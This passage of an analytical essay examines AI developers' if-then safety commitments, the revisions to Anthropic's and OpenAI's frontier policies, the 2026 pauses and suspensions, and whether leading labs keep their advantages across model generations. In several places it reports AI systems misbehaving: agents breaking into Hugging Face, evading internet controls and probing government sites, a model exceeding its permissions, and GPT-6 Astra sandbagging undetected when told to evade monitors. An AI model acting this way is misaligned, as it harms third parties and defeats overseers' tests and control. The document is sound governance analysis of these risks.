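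Karnofsky had already suggested in his primer that early commitments could contain escape clauses, allowing a developer to stop complying if a rival that ignores such rules is close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's original policy could be loosened only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund show that the second version was broader, allowing loosening if any rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and think an honest revision is better than a promise the company would not keep.

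Collingridge provides the best defence of rewriting if-then commitments. A rule for models that nobody has seen will contain mistakes, so it should be easy to correct. Anthropic's board has to approve changes, and the company publishes them, so outsiders can criticise them. But Collingridge wanted people to correct decisions when they discovered harm, and here the company bound by the rule decides what counts as a mistake.

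The company also decides whether a model has crossed the line. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing encourages superficial compliance, which he proposes to address with internal auditors. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave a similar reason for version 3.0, saying that costly consequences had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Stricter consequences can therefore make a company's judgment about whether a model has reached a threshold less reliable. Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, had already argued in his primer that companies would not restrain themselves for long when large profits were at stake, and that regulators would have to be stricter than the companies would be on their own.

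### Dangers that nobody listed

A tripwire covers only the dangers its authors foresaw. Leicht compares regulators to the British commanders at Singapore, who had heavy guns ready for an attack by sea from the south but lost the city to an army that came from the north.

Karnofsky concedes that today's tripwires may look irrelevant later, but replies that many different dangers call for the same safeguards. Secure storage of the weights, for example, would help against a thief who wanted the model for a purpose nobody had predicted. His argument holds for theft but is weaker for filters and refusals, which developers usually aim at particular subjects. It does not help with harms that build up through many small incidents, which Karnofsky thinks people should deal with as they appear.

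Commitments can also leave out a danger that someone has already foreseen. Karnofsky's 2024 list of six possible tripwires included a model that greatly speeds up the discovery of valuable security flaws in software. Anthropic had kept cyber operations under assessment without making them a formal category, and version 3.0 of its policy removed the references to them. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have thought such risks unlikely to be catastrophic. By April 2026 it had Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds such flaws and that Winter and Bullock cite as a reason not to wait.

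### Which conditions the commitment relies on

An if-then commitment depends most on condition (a), that someone can settle the rule before the developer trains or releases the model. Anthropic's experience suggests that the trigger is easier to settle early than the safeguards are, and that neither is as precise as a regulator would want.

An if-then commitment also relies on condition (b), that few people depend on the model yet, and it meets this condition better than most rules because the tests come before release. Anthropic intended its partners to keep access during a pause to models that had already passed, so customers would have missed only an improvement.

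The same policy was much gentler on a model already in use that proved more dangerous than the tests had shown. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks in existing uses. If it found an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers, and it expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model. The policy comes close to grandfathering such models because people would by then depend on them.

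Condition (c), that those who have to comply cannot block the rule, matters even when the developer has agreed to the rule in advance. The developer agrees while the rule is a small burden, and in a voluntary scheme it can change its mind when complying becomes a much larger one. Anthropic's 2023 policy included one promise aimed at this problem, that the company would manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, but the policy did not specify how much money the company would keep in reserve.

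## What happened when new models reached the thresholds

An if-then commitment reopens the early window only if the developer wrote it before the model existed, left it unchanged when the model arrived, and behaved differently because of it. A developer that writes a rule after the model exists can fit the rule to its product. If it changes the rule shortly before the model arrives, outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding a burden.

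It is hardest to check whether the developer behaved differently, because nobody can see what it would have done without the rule. Even if it had promised nothing, a company would have commercial reasons not to sell a product that gives advice on nerve gas. Delays, withheld features and expensive safeguards are better evidence than announcements, because companies rarely want them for their own sake.

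The table applies this test to five cases in which Anthropic or OpenAI judged a model against a threshold the company had published. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and the more serious Critical.

| Case | Written before the model? | Unchanged when the model arrived? | Did the developer act differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with known weapons, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, in 2023 | No. Anthropic narrowed the security standard that month | Yes. It added filters and security |
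| Anthropic: automated AI research, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic replaced it two weeks later | Slightly. It published a report on sabotage |
| OpenAI: High in biology, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Yes, with a definition three months old | Yes | Yes. It added safeguards |
| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes. It added safeguards |
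| OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The trigger, yes. The safeguards, no | The trigger, yes. OpenAI was rewriting the rest | Yes. It delayed some work and restricted access |

OpenAI kept its commitments best after the two High ratings, but those commitments were also the easiest to keep, because OpenAI had to add safeguards and did not have to stop developing the model.

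### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic had time to prepare for ASL-3. In October 2024, seven months before Claude Opus 4, it published a non-binding plan for four layers of protection against misuse. Anthropic would check who was using the model, filter requests and answers as they happened, review conversations afterwards with slower tools, and quickly fix any weakness that let through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Most of the plan remains in the July 2026 version of the policy, which lists filters, exemptions for trusted users, red teams and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic counts the pressure to prepare as one of the policy's successes.

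By the time Claude Opus 4 arrived, however, Anthropic had changed the 2023 rule several times. Under the original policy, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it had chosen the trigger while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought such a model needed ASL-3.

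The same revision dropped the sixfold safety margin and the rule about further training at 1 percent of the original cost. Anthropic replaced them with general instructions to match the effort of a likely attacker. But the revision was stricter in requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, whereas before it could rely on tests it had chosen in advance.

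Anthropic made two more changes in the weeks before it released Claude Opus 4. On 31 March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before training models at the current one. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it would review its whole list of thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards. It also added a threshold beyond ASL-3 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic therefore had a rule for later models in May 2025, although it was no longer required to write one.

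On 14 May Anthropic stopped requiring its storage of model weights to be secure against sophisticated insiders. Until then, its standard had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that advice on weapons becomes dangerous when many people can get it, and that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights.

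This argument is plausible for an insider who sells the weights to one buyer, but weaker for one who publishes them, since anyone could then remove the safeguards. Anthropic called the revision minor. The change may have been justified, but Anthropic made it in the month it first had to meet the standard. Outsiders cannot tell whether it had improved its analysis or run out of time.

Claude Opus 4 is still the best evidence that Anthropic's commitment worked. The company described the danger and the filters before the model existed, and it built them. Its security standard is weaker evidence, because Anthropic loosened the standard just before it applied.

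### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy ended that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its rivals do not.

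Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest safeguards will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic dropped the pledge because of a conflict it expected but had not yet faced, so no one can now test Williams and Freund's doubt that it would ever have paused.

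The difference between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends is clearest for models more dangerous than today's. One threshold concerns a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model have security good enough to stop well-funded attackers, roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover more uses, and that it will advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

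Another threshold concerns models that could automate AI research. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. Its own promises include ambitious security research projects and complete logs of its critical AI development work.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It will then wait until it can strongly argue that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether either situation applies.

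Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the ability to help develop a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger either promise. Whenever Anthropic changes the research threshold, it also changes when it has to wait.

Anthropic has changed that threshold several times. From March 2025 it had two thresholds: one for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and a higher one for a model that could cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to report on the risk that later models would sabotage its work, and it now published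 that report for Claude Opus 4.6.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the old thresholds. The current policy has no threshold for entry-level research. It deals with sabotage separately, and there Anthropic mainly promises to describe the risk in regular reports. Under the remaining research threshold, Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or whether AI is probably responsible for doubling the rate of AI progress.

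Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. If developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their training methods in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold.

In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count as doubling, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The threshold is meant to mark the point at which AI improvement becomes self-reinforcing, and the existing trend may continue if other factors hold progress back. This is a reasonable definition of runaway improvement, but it means that AI could do most of Anthropic's research without triggering the promises to delay, as long as something else, such as a shortage of chips, kept overall progress steady. Anthropic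 says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

Outsiders get more information in return for the lost pledge. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its rivals' models are riskier, its board and a separate body of trustees must approve the report. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which Williams and Freund point out it describes as "no hard commitments", although it accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, as any company is.

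### OpenAI from High to Critical

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards, using the same tests. It could not release a model that still scored High after safeguards, or further develop one that still scored Critical. In principle, an outsider with the scores could have checked whether OpenAI was following these rules.

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as more sharply focused on the risks that matter most. Under the new *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model's capabilities determine whether it is High or Critical, an internal group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. One of OpenAI's reasons for the rewrite was the pace of releases. Newer reasoning methods could unlock capabilities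 with less training, so the company wanted automated tests that could keep up. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because it did not think persuasion fitted its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The new framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. This clause is narrower than Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, because it applies only after a rival has released such a model. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it explained its decision to release GPT-6 Astra.

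The rewrite weakened some rules but tightened OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity by making it easier to reach. The 2023 version required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 version requires this only in many well-defended critical systems, and Astra's case rested largely on that part of the definition. Astra might have qualified under the old text anyway, because both versions also count a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal.

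In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described the extra safeguards, testing and security controls it was preparing. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since then.

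On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. In later tests, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026).

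OpenAI's rule about halting development of a Critical model never stopped work on Astra completely. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that some Astra training met the requirements while a significant number of tasks remained paused. OpenAI restarted its largest training run, for a future version of Astra, on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

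OpenAI can reply that it was not yet obliged to halt, because in August it had only failed to rule out a Critical rating, and by the time it gave the rating it had strengthened the safeguards. But if a halt is required only once the developer itself formally gives the rating, and not at the first warning signs as Karnofsky wanted, the developer can finish the safeguards first and never have to halt.

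In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also expected to update the text again before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after its first warning about Astra (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). According to *Path to Astra*, the safeguards had to stop malicious users from developing attacks on well-defended systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own. OpenAI had therefore written the trigger well before Astra, but was still working out the response after building the model.

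OpenAI monitored Astra whenever the model used tools, and estimated that this kind of monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered. It also trained Astra to refuse more often. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

When OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, it reserved the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people defending computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company would have little reason to interrupt paying customers' work unless it took the risk seriously.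 It is less clear whether OpenAI did so because of the framework or a recent accident.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without detection. OpenAI saw this mainly when it instructed the model to do so, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. But if-then commitments depend on tests that reveal what a model can do, so later thresholds could be harder to enforce if a successor used the same skill to hide a capability that should trigger them.

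Google DeepMind has also kept revising its framework. In September 2025 it sharpened its definitions of critical capability levels, the thresholds at which it considers stronger safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added a category of "tracked" levels in some areas. It is harder to judge whether these thresholds have changed its behaviour, because its original, looser framework made fewer promises that outsiders could check.

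### What held models back in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately paused some uses of its frontier models in research, including any that could run code. It then stopped, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release.

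OpenAI attributes its two-week pause that summer to the Hugging Face break-in, and its further pause on 7 August to early evidence that Astra might be Critical. In the second pause, it stopped work that did not meet its stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, so a rule written in advance contributed to the second pause. OpenAI held back its largest training run while it dealt with both problems.

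The break-in also exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI believes that its customer safeguards would have prevented it, but the company had not applied its monitoring to every internal test and training run. The 2025 framework required security controls during the development of High models, but only Critical models had to meet the stricter requirement of safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The unreleased OpenAI model harmed another company in the months before release, which those who think the window reopens treat as the safe time to act. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* argued that the bigger test would be whether OpenAI made its emergency safeguards permanent in the next framework.

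In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. News reports attributed the pause to different incidents. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around the controls on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents probing US government websites over the summer.

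Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its permissions in internal tests. This is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind than any of the pauses, because a bad test result stopped a release before any customer depended on the model. But the result concerned the model's behaviour, while the thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern capabilities.

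The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was different because a government ordered the restriction and the model was already on sale. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards removed for trusted security partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

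Anthropic believes the order was a response to one narrow jailbreak that someone had shared with the government, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*, a post by the software company Appwrite. If so, a discovery after release led to the order, and the government used a general power over exports. Anthropic's own policy played no part. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

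The order supports Ball's view that the federal government can act quickly when it is alarmed. Anthropic could not block the order, although people already depended on the model. But the government used an imprecise tool. It restricted access by nationality, and American customers lost the model too as a result.

There is also reason to doubt that the order was only about safety. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal judge blocked the label, finding that the government seemed to want to punish the company. *Who pulls the plug*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that the June order may therefore not have been neutral oversight, and notes that customers outside the United States lost access whatever the motive.

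## What developers carry from one generation to the next: chips, capital, staff and know-how

The objection to the argument that the window reopens is that a developer keeps its chips, money and staff when it replaces a model. Management scholars have long studied whether established firms in other industries keep their advantages after a breakthrough. Some breakthroughs ruined those firms, while others made them stronger.

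### Two theories of who wins after a breakthrough

In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson distinguished competence-enhancing breakthroughs, which build on the skills of established firms, from competence-destroying ones, which make those skills obsolete. Established firms tend to lead in the first case, and newcomers have a chance to lead in the second.

Whether a new model generation favours the established developers depends on how it is made. Developers made reasoning models by training existing models further, so companies that already had good models had an advantage. A generation built on a different design might not give them that advantage. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) discusses possible alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One is the liquid neural network, which may need less computing power and adapt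 better to new information. If it replaced the transformer, much of what developers know about training large transformers would lose its value.

Even when a new technology makes their old skills obsolete, established companies might learn the new ones. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* compares two breakthroughs in cancer drug research and argues that scholars should look at how easily firms can acquire new skills, as well as how fast the old ones become obsolete. Access to the transformer was easy because Google's researchers described it in a free online paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

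The other theory, also from 1986, is David Teece's account of who profits from an invention. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner, but as *Going Headless* (2026) summarises Teece's argument, the value went to "whoever owned the complementary assets". These are what an inventor needs to turn an invention into a business, and *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) lists manufacturing, distribution, service, brand and regulatory approval among them. They matter most when rivals can easily copy the invention.

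Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's idea of complementary assets to generative AI and name six: computing facilities, the capacity to serve a model to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and the improvements that come from users' feedback. A developer keeps all six when it replaces a model. The economists therefore expect a few firms to control the underlying models while newcomers build applications on top of them, much as app makers do with smartphones.

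The two theories differ most when a new generation makes old skills obsolete. Tushman and Anderson would expect a newcomer to take the lead. Teece would expect the newcomer to need assets that the established firms own, so those firms would still get much of the profit.

OpenAI's rise fits a weaker version of Teece's theory, in which a newcomer needs access to the assets but does not have to own them. The owner can then profit from whichever newcomer succeeds. In 2022 Google had the invention and far more of the assets, yet OpenAI used computing power from Microsoft to take the lead and kept it for most of the following year.

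Azoulay and colleagues also admit that the decisive assets may not exist yet, because nobody knows what will hold back the use of AI across the economy. Even if those assets don't exist yet, they expect a few firms to dominate, though some of them might not have been founded when the paper was written.

### Which companies have led

The models that clearly set records on Epoch AI's capability index came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI set one first, Anthropic followed in February 2024, and Google had done so by November 2025 at the latest. xAI has a partial claim because its Grok 4 scored 147.10 in July 2025, the same as OpenAI's o3 to two decimal places. GPT-5 beat both a month later.

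So two or three companies joined the list in more than three years, and every record-setter in the first half of 2026 came from a company that had led before. Some of the newcomers also had earlier ties to the industry. Google had invented the transformer, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Only xAI, founded in 2023, started after the current race had begun.

Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

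### Chips and money

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents nearly all |
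| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents nearly all |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, which also rents to rivals |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch does not know how their parent companies divide chips between their AI laboratories and other work.

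Developers add chips too quickly to rely on the same ones for one model after another. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so at least three quarters of the computing capacity it used a year later was new to it. A developer mainly carries over its ability to obtain more chips, through suppliers who will reserve capacity and investors who will pay for it. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. During 2026 it went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra, with at least three numbered models in between, so a single annual budget covered several flagship models.

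A developer also uses its chips for several generations at once, serving customers with one model while preparing the next. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about equally between serving customers and research, which includes training. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce a model.

The companies that own the chips are more firmly established than the developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these five companies for computing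 power. Both reportedly want chips of their own, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Capital spending by the big cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Epoch AI puts total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Investors have bet much of this money on better models. Developers and their suppliers have therefore already spent money on the next model, even if it has no customers. This weakens the hope that developers will accept conditions more readily on a model they have not built than on one they already sell.

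How hard developers would resist a rule depends on what it requires. A rule that requires filters adds a cost to the next model, whereas one that stops its training could leave chips idle, though the developer could use some of them to serve its existing models. Epoch's researchers find that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so a developer forced to pause training in 2026 would probably have had paying customers for the spare capacity.

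Growth in the leading laboratories' computing power may also slow. They have expanded faster than the world's stock of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Once they use most of the stock, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. New generations might then arrive more slowly, giving governments more time between them, but the same companies would still hold the chips.

### Staff and know-how

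Making a good model takes know-how as well as money and chips. Azoulay and colleagues separate the science of training a model, which universities teach, from the craft, which people learn on the job. Experienced researchers develop a feel for which design to use, how to prepare the data and what to do when a training run goes wrong. Few textbooks cover this, and they learn much of it by trial and error.

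Practical knowledge of how to train models spreads slowly. The science of recombining DNA was public, but for years the technique spread mainly through long apprenticeships with the researchers who had pioneered it. In 2022, Meta gave outsiders an unusual view of model training when it published the log books from training its OPT model. A team that has solved training problems on one model can use what it learned on the next, even if the two models share no weights.

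Companies cannot keep this knowledge to themselves for ever, because staff leave. Anthropic, for example, was founded by former OpenAI employees. But the knowledge usually stays within the small group of companies that can pay for large experiments. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes in a 2026 paper that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government that recruited the best of them into a secret programme would find the programme hard to hide.

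A leak in 2023 showed that a developer can lose control of a model without losing the ability to make one. Meta was giving approved researchers access to its Llama model when someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan, about a week after applications opened. Within a month outsiders had produced many variants. By the end of the year, 30 percent of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

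Azoulay and colleagues conclude that leading firms cannot reliably keep a model's inner workings secret. But customers still adopted the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google after Llama's weights leaked, and the leak did not give anyone the means to train Llama's successor. For that generation, Meta was gathering 350,000 H100 chips, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Meta would still have controlled how it trained the new model even if it gave the weights away.

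### Models that help build their successors

Developers also carry over the model itself, which they now use to help build the next one. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February.

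OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

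These figures come from companies that benefit from looking advanced, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26 percent estimate. A share of code also doesn't measure a share of progress, since an easy program and a hard one may have the same number of lines. The trend is more credible than the exact numbers, because both companies describe substantial work that their models could not do a year or two earlier.

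If the direction is right, condition (b), that few people depend on a new model yet, fails first inside the company that made it. A developer may rely on an unreleased model to write code and run experiments well before customers see it. A government that ordered the developer to stop using that model would also delay the next model, so the developer would have a strong reason to object.

A developer can use a new model in its own research before rivals can. This head start usually ends when the model goes on sale, because competitors can then pay to use it in theirs. It lasts longer if the company keeps its most capable version to itself.

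### Barnett's ways of losing control

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to stop AI development if they one day decide it is too dangerous to continue. This question is narrower than Collingridge's, which covers any change to a technology. Barnett imagines an international agreement that bans training above a certain amount of computing power. States would gather AI chips in monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that undermines the limit, and check on each other. He then lists 15 developments that would make such an agreement harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

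| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible (4) | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement; methods for deceiving chip monitors |
| Difficult to reverse (6) | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | Better training methods; new kinds of AI or more computing at the time of use; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can run and copy itself without people |

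Barnett bases the ratings on his own reasoning, and he admits that nobody knows exactly where the points of no return lie. Readers can still use the list to ask which of these losses a new model generation would undo.

It would undo none of the five in the last row and could make them worse. A new generation usually comes with better training methods, which researchers still know after the model is retired. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in California's SB 1047, would take between a third and a sixtieth as many operations a year later. Someone might eventually be able to train a dangerous model on chips that no government monitors.

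A dangerous model also remains usable after a successor replaces it in the developer's app, because copies of its weights still exist. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte, and developers save many copies during training. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, because a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival.

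Barnett rates losing track of chips as difficult to reverse, and untracked chips become more useful as training methods improve. People's dependence on AI also mostly carries over when a service moves to a new model. A new generation of chips would help governance more than a new generation of models, because governments could require each new chip to prove its location before it will work. This would not reveal the older chips already in circulation.

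A new model could alarm governments and so help undo some of the losses that Barnett considers reversible. He thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their mistrust. The American order against Claude Fable 5, issued three days after the model's release, shows that a single model can prompt a government to act quickly, although that order involved no agreement.

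Part of Barnett's plan fits the argument that the window reopens. People could keep using existing models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous, so a ban on training the next one would take nothing away from them. He also points out that chip monitoring matters less for rules based on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety policies. A government that lost the ability to halt AI development could still enforce modest duties on the companies that sell AI.

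### New entrants and the shrinking value of scale

Some companies have caught up with established firms without the same resources, and the theory that assets protect those firms has to account for this. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) described Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 as closing in on American models released only months earlier. In Epoch's table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026, about the same as the 150.0 GPT-5 scored eight and a half months earlier. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used roughly 10^25 operations to train V4-Pro and that OpenAI used nearly seven times as many for GPT-5, though it labels the OpenAI figure speculative.

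If the estimates hold, the computing power needed for that score fell at a rate of about fifteenfold a year, well within the range Barnett cites. But catching up this way still left DeepSeek behind, because it reached a level that OpenAI had already passed, and by then GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.

xAI got further by spending more. Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored almost three points higher. Large-scale computing took a two-year-old company level with o3 but did not keep it there. In April 2026 its Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9, nine points behind GPT-5.4 Pro and behind the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released the same week by the Chinese company Moonshot. SpaceX now rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of the rivals that xAI was trying to catch.

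Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months, according to Epoch AI, slightly more than the gap it measured in October 2025. The delay can look longer for individual models. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it scored 152.7. Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded that score seven months earlier, though the margins of error are several points wide.

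In 2024 Azoulay and colleagues hoped that Meta might act as a "rogue" technology giant and keep the market open by publishing its models. But Meta offered Muse Spark, its main model of April 2026, through an API and did not publish the weights. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's table are now Chinese.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage of great scale will eventually shrink by itself. They start from a formula that relates effective computing power, *C*, to loss, *L*, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

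*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing removes the final 1.7. Each tenfold increase in *C* cuts the rest by about 30 percent, so each reduction is smaller than the last.

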